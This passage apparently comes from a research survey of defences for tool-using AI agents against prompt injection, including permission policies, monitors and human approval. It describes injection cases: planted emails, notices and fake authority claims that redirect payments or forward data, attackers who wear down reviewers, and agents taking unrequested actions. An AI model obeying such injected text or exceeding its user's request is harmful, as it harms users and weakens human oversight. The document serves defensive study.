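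The third step is worded this way because of a bug in an earlier prototype. The prototype only checked whether the amount was above the limit. Programming languages have a special value meaning "not a number", and any comparison with it is false. An amount with this value therefore never counted as above the limit, and the prototype let it through.

In the main demonstration, a fixed model output contained a call to change a simulated shop's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change. With ScopeGate in place, the same call failed at the second step. ScopeGate also blocked 48 prepared attacks, such as misspelt tool names and disguised characters. Another model then attacked it for 40 rounds, receiving the reason for each denial, and none of its 29 unauthorised calls got through. In a further test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten are too few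 to show how often such rules would obstruct real work.

### Hiding forbidden tools

Tool-level permissions also need code to enforce them. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) tested what happens when only the prompt states the permissions. The May 2026 experiment used 507 tools for services such as payments, messaging and code hosting. Its 200 tasks were meant to get an agent that works in one area to use a tool from another. In one task, someone who claims to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

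| Model | No guidance | List of allowed tools in the prompt | Forbidden tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |

Models chose forbidden tools in 48 to 68 per cent of cases when they had no instructions about permissions. The paper's abstract wrongly describes these rates as occurring "even when explicitly instructed not to". The middle column gives the results with written rules, which vary so much between models that an operator could not predict how well a list would work.

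The rates in both columns may also be too high, because the software forced the models to call a tool. In a separate test, Uppala let the models decline and gave them 100 requests that their permitted tools could not satisfy. With only the written list, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call in 99 per cent of cases, compared with 35 per cent for Qwen and 13 per cent for Llama. All three are small models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current ones.

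The zeros in the last column follow from the design and would hold for any model. A proxy between the agent and the tools removes forbidden tools from the list before the model receives it. Preparing the shortened list typically took about 1.5 milliseconds in a local test. An injected instruction could still name a tool the model was never shown, so the proxy checks the agent's role again when a call arrives. Compared with the written list, hiding tools raised Llama's success rate on legitimate requests from 77.9 to 82.1 per cent and lowered Qwen's from 60.7 to 48.6 per cent, although the proxy never blocked a permitted call.

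A tool can't be hidden from an agent when the task needs it. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes an example from AgentDojo in which a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The correct call changes the amount of scheduled payment 7 to 1,200. The notice also contains an injected instruction to use the same tool on payment 6, the user's Spotify subscription, and redirect it to the attacker's account. A defence that checks only tool names can't distinguish between the two calls.

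Most of AgentDojo's attacks are easier to stop than this one. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) sorted the benchmark's 629 cases and found that 524 need a tool the user's task does not, while 85 use only tools the task requires. They could not classify the other 20. A list of the tools allowed for a task can therefore do well on AgentDojo and badly elsewhere. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model write such a list for each task. The lists ruled out 83 to 87 per cent of attacks on AgentDojo. They ruled out only 32 per cent on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, for which the researchers wrote attacks that use the tools each task needs.

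### Progent's rules for arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions, such as an exact recipient, a maximum amount or a pattern of text. Code applies the rules that forbid calls first, and blocks any call that no rule allows. The model receives an explanation of the block, so it can carry on with the rest of the task.

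In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. The policy changes as the agent works:

1. A model reads the user's request and writes the first policy, which allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules that allow reading mail and posting to Slack. These expand the policy, so they need approval.
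3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes allowing messages to that name only. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the code blocks the call. If the injection also misleads the model that writes the policy, the rule it proposes is an expansion and needs approval.

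Shi and colleagues write A(P) for the set of all calls that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect without approval only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy allows only calls that the old policy already allowed. A solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula can ever be true, checks this for all possible arguments. The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow between approvals, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

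With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on Agent Security Bench. In these tests, the software approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the solver's check added no protection and the low rates came from the policies the model wrote. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. This reviewer had fairly few decisions to make, because 6 per cent of updates were expansions.

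### ToolFence's rules about sources

ToolFence adds rules about where an argument must come from. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a model turns the user's request into a set of permissions. Each permission specifies a tool, how many times the agent may use it, and one of three requirements for every argument:

- An attested argument must match a value in the user's request or in a trusted record.
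- A derived argument must appear in the output of a particular source, such as a bill that the user named.
- A free argument is up to the agent, because it doesn't affect what the call is authorised to do.

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. The amount is attested, and the recipient is derived from the bill. If a stranger's message leads the model to enter another account, the code blocks the call because that account did not come from the bill. The correct payment uses up the permission, so an injection cannot make the agent pay twice. Like a system of data labels, ToolFence checks where values came from, but the model still chooses its own steps.

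If the task needs a step that the first set of permissions doesn't cover, the agent can request a new permission, which a separate model grants or refuses. Li and colleagues tested the whole system with several models. The table gives their results for Qwen3-max, with the undefended agent's figure first in each pair.

| Benchmark | Where the attack text is | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
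|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Emails, files and web pages | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | 55.2% → 62.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | Tool results and memory | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% | 46.3% → 48.4% |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% | 43.4% → 56.2% |
| AgentLAB | Several records in a long task | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% | 35.1% → 50.3% |

ToolFence reduced agents' useful work only slightly when there was no attack, and it helped them complete more of their users' tasks during an attack. On a sample of AgentDojo cases, it took 1.63 times as long as the undefended agent, while CaMeL took 12.95 times as long.

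In tests with Llama 3.3 70B on Agent Security Bench, Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed. Removing the requirements for arguments raised the attack success rate from 5.1 to 24.0 per cent. Removing the option of new permissions barely changed that rate but lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3 to 35.8 per cent.

The zero on AgentDojo should be treated with some caution, because the attacks followed six standard styles and nobody had adapted them to ToolFence. AgentLAB better indicates what a patient attacker might achieve. Its attacks spread false information across search results, emails and calendar entries, so that a harmful action looks necessary for the task. The model that reviews new permissions may then grant one that is too broad.

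### Who writes the policy

All these checks depend on the right rules. Mellafe Zuvic leaves writing them to the company that operates the agent, and insists that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly, so that an attacker who controls the model cannot influence the rules. This approach suits an agent with a narrow job, such as paying a shop's known accounts.

An administrator who writes rules in advance does not know what each user will ask for. In an example from Tiffany and colleagues, a personal assistant needs its payment tool when the user says "refund the person who sent me money last week", but not when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. A fixed rule has to allow payments in both cases or neither. The administrator could add exceptions, but Hardy's experience at Tymshare suggests that these can cause new problems. The rule for opening a file there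 eventually contained fourteen logical operators. Each new permission made some previously secure programs insecure, and each new restriction broke legitimate ones.

Users know what they want, but they may not turn it into firm rules. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance. One group set rules in advance for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. This group's blocking rate for unrequested actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who judged every action individually. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went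 ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules, so assignment was not fully random.

Another option is to derive the rules from each request. For the refund, Sapien can require the agent to list the user's transactions first, and then allow a payment only to someone who sent the user money in the past week, and only for that amount. An administrator could not have specified the right name and amount in advance.

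These rules can only be as precise as the request. If the user says "reply to Bob" and an attacker has also written under that name, the policy may allow a reply to either. If the user tells the agent to do whatever is on a web page's to-do list, anyone who can edit the page can add to the agent's permissions. The request can also contain the attacker's data. In a test of how narrow permissions should be, ToolFence wrongly allowed five of 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. A check on sources could not catch this because the number came from the user's request.

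Requests are in ordinary language, so Progent, ToolFence and Sapien all use a model to translate them into rules. Mellafe Zuvic's principle would exclude all three. Their designers reply that the model writing the first policy sees only the user's request and trusted information about the tools, so a stranger's text cannot reach it. This is a good answer for the first policy but a weaker one for Progent's later updates, because the model that proposes them reads tool results, and someone has to judge any expansion of permissions.

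Keeping hostile text away from the model also does not prevent ordinary mistakes. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that a model given a single attempt got wrong 62.5 per cent of the policies meant to deny access. Some were valid code that forbade nothing. The model also left out the ownership condition in 60 per cent of the policies that needed one. In one kind of error, a rule for "the assigned nurse" applied to every nurse. The single attempt was the baseline for the paper's proposed improvement, so a more careful process may do better.

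Sapien has the model check its own draft policy before using it. To test the policies, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, and examined whether the policy allowed any series of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Depending on the model, Sapien's policies ruled out 93 to 95 per cent of attacks on AgentDojo and 62 to 85 per cent on Toolathlon. Loosely written rules accounted for 16 per cent of the attacks it missed on Toolathlon. The rest depended on the meaning of text, which fixed rules cannot judge. For example, an attack might put a false statement in a report the user had asked for.

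A draft policy can also be too strict. One Sapien rule required "London Luxury Hotel", but the database had "London Luxury", so the agent could not complete a legitimate task. Such failures were fairly rare, and agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than unrestricted agents. Writing the policy took an average of 148 seconds per task on Toolathlon.

Progent lets companies combine these approaches. Administrators can write fixed rules that take priority over the model's policy for a task, so that policy cannot permit anything the rules forbid. Trident's root policy has the same role. If the model writes a bad policy, the agent can do harm only within the administrator's limits, but those limits must still allow payments if the agent needs to make them.

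A company can measure how much unnecessary access a policy allows by testing it with calls the agent never made. Sharma and colleagues present a defence with many calls that the task does not need and add up those it allows, weighting each by its possible harm, from 1 for reading something unnecessary to 27 for an irreversible payment. Two of the defences they tested had almost the same score, but agents completed 37 percentage points more of the users' tasks with one than with the other. That defence was also slightly stricter, so a company does not always have to loosen its policy for an agent to complete more tasks.

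## An experiment comparing prompts, fixed rules and human approval

Researchers usually test prompts, monitors and human approval on different tasks and measure success differently, so it is hard to tell which protects best. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compares all three on the same 13 tasks, using one measure of harm. It tests prompts and monitors with two small language models. Its results on human approval come only from a simulation that uses formulas in place of the model and the reviewer.

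### Tasks, attackers and a scale of harm

The test environment has 12 tools. Five of them bring in text, for example by reading an email or querying a database, and the attacker's instructions arrive through these tools. The other seven have effects, such as deleting a file, sending an email or adjusting a machine's setpoint (the value its controller tries to maintain).

After each run, a separate program compares the actions that took place with what the user's request authorised. It scores the run by its worst unauthorised action, from 3 for writing a file to 9 for changing a setpoint and 10 for sending out confidential data. A run with no unauthorised actions scores 0. Harm is the average score across runs, and scores of 8 or more count as severe. An ordinary attack success rate would count a false note in a file and a changed setpoint equally.

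The study has five types of attacker:

- A naive attacker plants a plain instruction.
- A second attacker claims to have authority.
- A third disguises the instruction.
- An adaptive attacker makes up to 25 attempts, varies the values in the call and remembers which versions failed.
- The strongest attacker controls the model completely and tries every attack in the study's collection.

The last two appear only in the simulation. The runs with real models used fixed attack texts.

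### Four monitors of increasing strictness

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to a colleague. The weakest monitor allows the agent to email anyone, because the task requires the email tool. The next two also check the recipient, but only the stricter one gives much protection against an address written to look like a permitted one. The strictest monitor allows only the actions that this request authorises, and has a separate rule to stop confidential data from leaving.

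Aljumaily and colleagues ran 33 harmful variants of tool calls through each monitor's code. They used no model, so the results do not depend on how often a model follows an injected instruction.

| Monitor | What it checks | Harmful variants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Whether the task may use this tool | 27 of 33 |
| Simple argument checks | The tool and the values in the call | 18 of 33 |
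| Hardened argument checks | The same, with protection against disguised values | 6 of 33 |
| Task-specific permissions | Whether the user's request authorises this action, and whether confidential data would leave | 1 of 33 |

The simple and hardened checks differ mainly in how carefully they were programmed. Ordinary tests can easily miss flaws like those in the simple checks, or the "not a number" bug in ScopeGate's prototype. In the simulation, a single disguised instruction succeeded 15 per cent of the time against both versions. The adaptive attacker eventually succeeded in 85 per cent of campaigns against the simple checks, which did no better than the tool list, and in 31 per cent against the hardened checks.

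### Results with two real models

The real models were the 1.5 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model. Each received 156 attacks per defence. The table shows how often the model proposed the attacker's call and how often the attacker achieved their goal.

| Defence | 1.5B: proposed | 1.5B: achieved | 7B: proposed | 7B: achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
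| Protective prompt | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Protective prompt and spotlighting | 47% | 42% | 42% | 40% |
| Spotlighting and a detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Tool list | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 67% | 10% | 81% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Task-specific permissions | 64% | 1.3% | 84% | 7.7% |

The strictest monitor did not make the models more resistant to attack. They still proposed the attacker's call in 64 and 84 per cent of runs, but the monitor let through only 2 and 12 of the 156 attacks. All 14 successful attacks came from one task, which each model attempted 12 times under attack, so the larger model failed that task every time.

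The strictest monitor did so well on the other 12 tasks partly because its permissions are the same as the list of authorised actions that the scoring program uses, which gives it a perfect policy for almost everything the program can detect. A real company's policy would have gaps. In the simulation with a fully compromised model, average harm with this monitor rose from 0.69 with the complete policy to 1.62 when each rule had an 80 per cent chance of being present, and to 3.21 when that chance was 60 per cent.

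The hardened checks showed no clear advantage over the simple ones in this experiment, because the models did not disguise the values in their calls. The evidence for hardening therefore comes from the 33 variants and the simulation.

The effect of the defences inside the prompt depended much more on the model. The protective prompt made no measurable difference to the smaller model but reduced the larger one's obedience by 31 percentage points. From these results, Aljumaily and colleagues estimated the success rate of an attacker who had ten attempts and used the most effective type of attack text. The estimates were 85 to 91 per cent against the protective prompt, 60 to 84 per cent with spotlighting added, and 8 per cent against the strictest monitor.

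### Where the real models contradicted the simulation

The simulation assumes that defences in the prompt weaken as an attacker keeps trying, so a persistent attacker eventually beats all of them, including the detector. The larger model's results contradict this. With spotlighting and a detector, none of the 156 attacks succeeded, and the estimated success rate over ten attempts was also zero, compared with 38 per cent for the smaller model.

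These attacks were fixed texts, not written to fool the detector. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to detectors and usually got past them, so the result of zero does not show that this detector is secure. But these runs also do not support the 100 per cent success rate assumed in the simulation.

A second assumption of the simulation, that the model obeys more often as attacks get stronger, also failed in a separate test. The smaller model faced six levels of attack, meant to increase in strength, and obeyed 4, 21, 50, 4, 0 and 4 per cent of the time. The levels turned out to be different kinds of attack, some more effective than others. This matters less for the monitors, because the simulation also tests them with a model that always obeys.

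Both models are also far weaker than the ones most companies would choose. In an evaluation Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, attacks succeeded an average of 0.09 per cent of the time against its latest models without added safeguards, and 19 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access to the machine. A monitor in front of such models would have far fewer attacks to block than one in front of a small Qwen model.

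### The cost to ordinary work

The larger model's success rate on ordinary tasks was 99 per cent with or without the strictest monitor. The monitor raised the smaller model's success rate from 50 to 71 per cent. Without a monitor, the smaller model took unauthorised actions in 40 per cent of runs even when nobody was attacking it, and blocking those actions helped it complete its tasks. Adding spotlighting and a detector to the monitor lowered the smaller model's success rate to 44 per cent.

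Each of these figures is imprecise because it comes from only 78 runs. The tasks also suit a monitor, because the researchers wrote all 13 and could specify what each request authorised. Policies reduce task completion much more when the steps depend on what an email says, as the tests of CaMeL and FIDES on Trident's benchmark showed. The simulation includes a few legitimate actions that no rule anticipated, and in it the strictest monitor lowered completion from 100 to 98 per cent.

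### False content in a permitted action

In the task where the strictest monitor failed, the user asks for a report on pressure readings, and an injection makes the agent write that the pressure is normal. The tool and the file are both correct for that request, and the monitor has no rule that could detect the false content.

*CapLite* (2026), a separate defence for small models, shares the limitation that injected text can still alter the agent's final answer. Before the agent reads any tool results, CapLite fixes every action that will change something. The paper reports no policy violations in 25,452 runs.

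When the simulated attacker controlled the model completely, 23 per cent of runs behind the strictest monitor ended in this kind of harm (three of the 13 tasks). The average harm of 0.69 may understate the problem, because the scale gives every file a score of 3, whatever it contains. If a false pressure report were scored 9, the same failures would average about 2.1. In the real runs, the scoring program also counted a report as false only if it contained the attacker's exact phrase, so it missed paraphrases.

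### Human approval in the simulation

A person could catch a false report by comparing it with the readings. Aljumaily and colleagues assume that a fresh reviewer catches 90 per cent of harmful requests and that this share falls with overwork and repetition:

h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ

Here, h is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful request, L is the average number of approval requests per ordinary task, and k is the number of earlier attempts and requests by the attacker. When L is 0.6, the reviewer catches 74 per cent of harmful requests at first, but only 36 per cent once k reaches ten.

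The next table shows the simulated results when the attacker fully controls the model. "Approval after untrusted text" means that once the session has read untrusted data, a person must approve every action that changes something, including writing a file. Otherwise, only severe actions need approval.

| Defence | Runs with severe harm | Average harm | Requests per ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|
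| Approval after untrusted text, no monitor | 100% | 10.00 | 0.60 |
| Tool list and approval after untrusted text | 54% | 5.92 | 0.57 |
| Hardened checks and approval after untrusted text | 2% | 1.70 | 0.56 |
| Strictest monitor alone | 0% | 0.69 | None |
| Strictest monitor and approval of severe actions | 0% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Strictest monitor and approval after untrusted text | 0% | 0.26 | 0.57 |

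Without a monitor, human approval fails because the attacker can keep asking. Fatigue makes this worse but is not the main cause. When the researchers removed its effects from the simulation, 93 per cent of runs still ended in severe harm. If a reviewer always has a 10 per cent chance of missing a harmful request, the chance of missing at least one of 25 is also about 93 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁵).

Asking a person to approve only severe actions adds work but no protection when the strictest monitor is in place, because the monitor has already blocked the harmful ones. Having a person review the minor actions the monitor allows, such as writing the pressure report, reduces the remaining harm by 62 per cent, and about 1 per cent fewer ordinary tasks succeed.

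That benefit depends on the software detecting that a session has read untrusted text. If it never does, harm returns to 0.69, the level with the monitor alone. Missed detections do more harm when the monitor is weaker. To save reviewers' time, the researchers tried the hardened checks with approval required only for actions scoring 10, unless the session had read untrusted text. When the software failed to detect such text, severe harm occurred in 7.7 per cent of runs, compared with 1.7 per cent under the original threshold of 8.

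### A fixed limit on requests

Code can deny every request after a set number in one run, to stop an attacker from wearing the reviewer down. In the simulation, this limit helps without a monitor only if it is very low. Severe harm occurs in 17 per cent of runs with a limit of one request, 37 per cent with two, 73 per cent with four and 98 per cent with eight. With the strictest monitor, a limit of one reduces average harm from 0.24 to 0.04 and completion of ordinary tasks from 96.9 to 96.4 per cent.

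Two coding agents already have related limits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks actions in place of the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the model and escalates to a person, or ends the process if nobody is available. OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewing model, and its software ends a run after repeated denials, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

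These limits count a model's refusals, whereas the limit in the simulation counts requests to a person. Claude Code also differs by giving the decision back to the user once a limit is reached, so an agent that keeps trying can still reach a tired reviewer.

### How carefully people review requests

Tests with people suggest that the assumed 90 per cent is far too high for routine prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers blocked it. The share was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

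Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default, and the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, a reviewer who catches one harmful request in seven would remove little of the 0.69 that the strictest monitor leaves. In an earlier test, the classifier also missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases where an agent had exceeded its instructions, and Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

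Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48 per cent said that they read requests carefully, 21 per cent that they approved by default, and 34 per cent that they had become less careful over time. People may well overstate their care in such surveys.

Records of code reviews show a similar trend. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in their earlier reviews to 36.8 per cent in their later ones. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenth of their reviews. The agents' code may also have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

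Some users avoid the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that 80 involved automatically approved actions, for example because the user had switched prompts off. In 31 reports, some of which were also among those 80, the prompt did not make the command's effects clear. Trębacz and colleagues warn that frequent prompts also lead people to write overly broad rules, such as allowing every command that begins with "python".

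In Yan's simulated day, people who judged every action individually approved 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond their request. They made only 18 decisions, so fatigue cannot explain all the bad approvals. They allowed 88 per cent of unrequested calls to the airport and 21 per cent of public posts about the user's travels. Many probably approved the call because it seemed helpful.

False content may be even harder for people to catch. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. In one task, tampered data distorted a medical report. With only a general warning at the start, people noticed something wrong 8.6 per cent of the time. An alert that interrupted them at the suspicious output raised this to 25 per cent. Technical experts did slightly worse than other participants. In the simulation, a reviewer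 helps most by catching this kind of deception.

Better prompts can help when the evidence is in the agent's earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user allows an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. An injection makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and recipient are permitted, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

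The researchers had 80 volunteers judge such requests, with 20 people using each of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
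| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

For the invoices, the last prompt states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long over each decision as they did with the short description. Someone who answers dozens of prompts a day may not keep up that effort.
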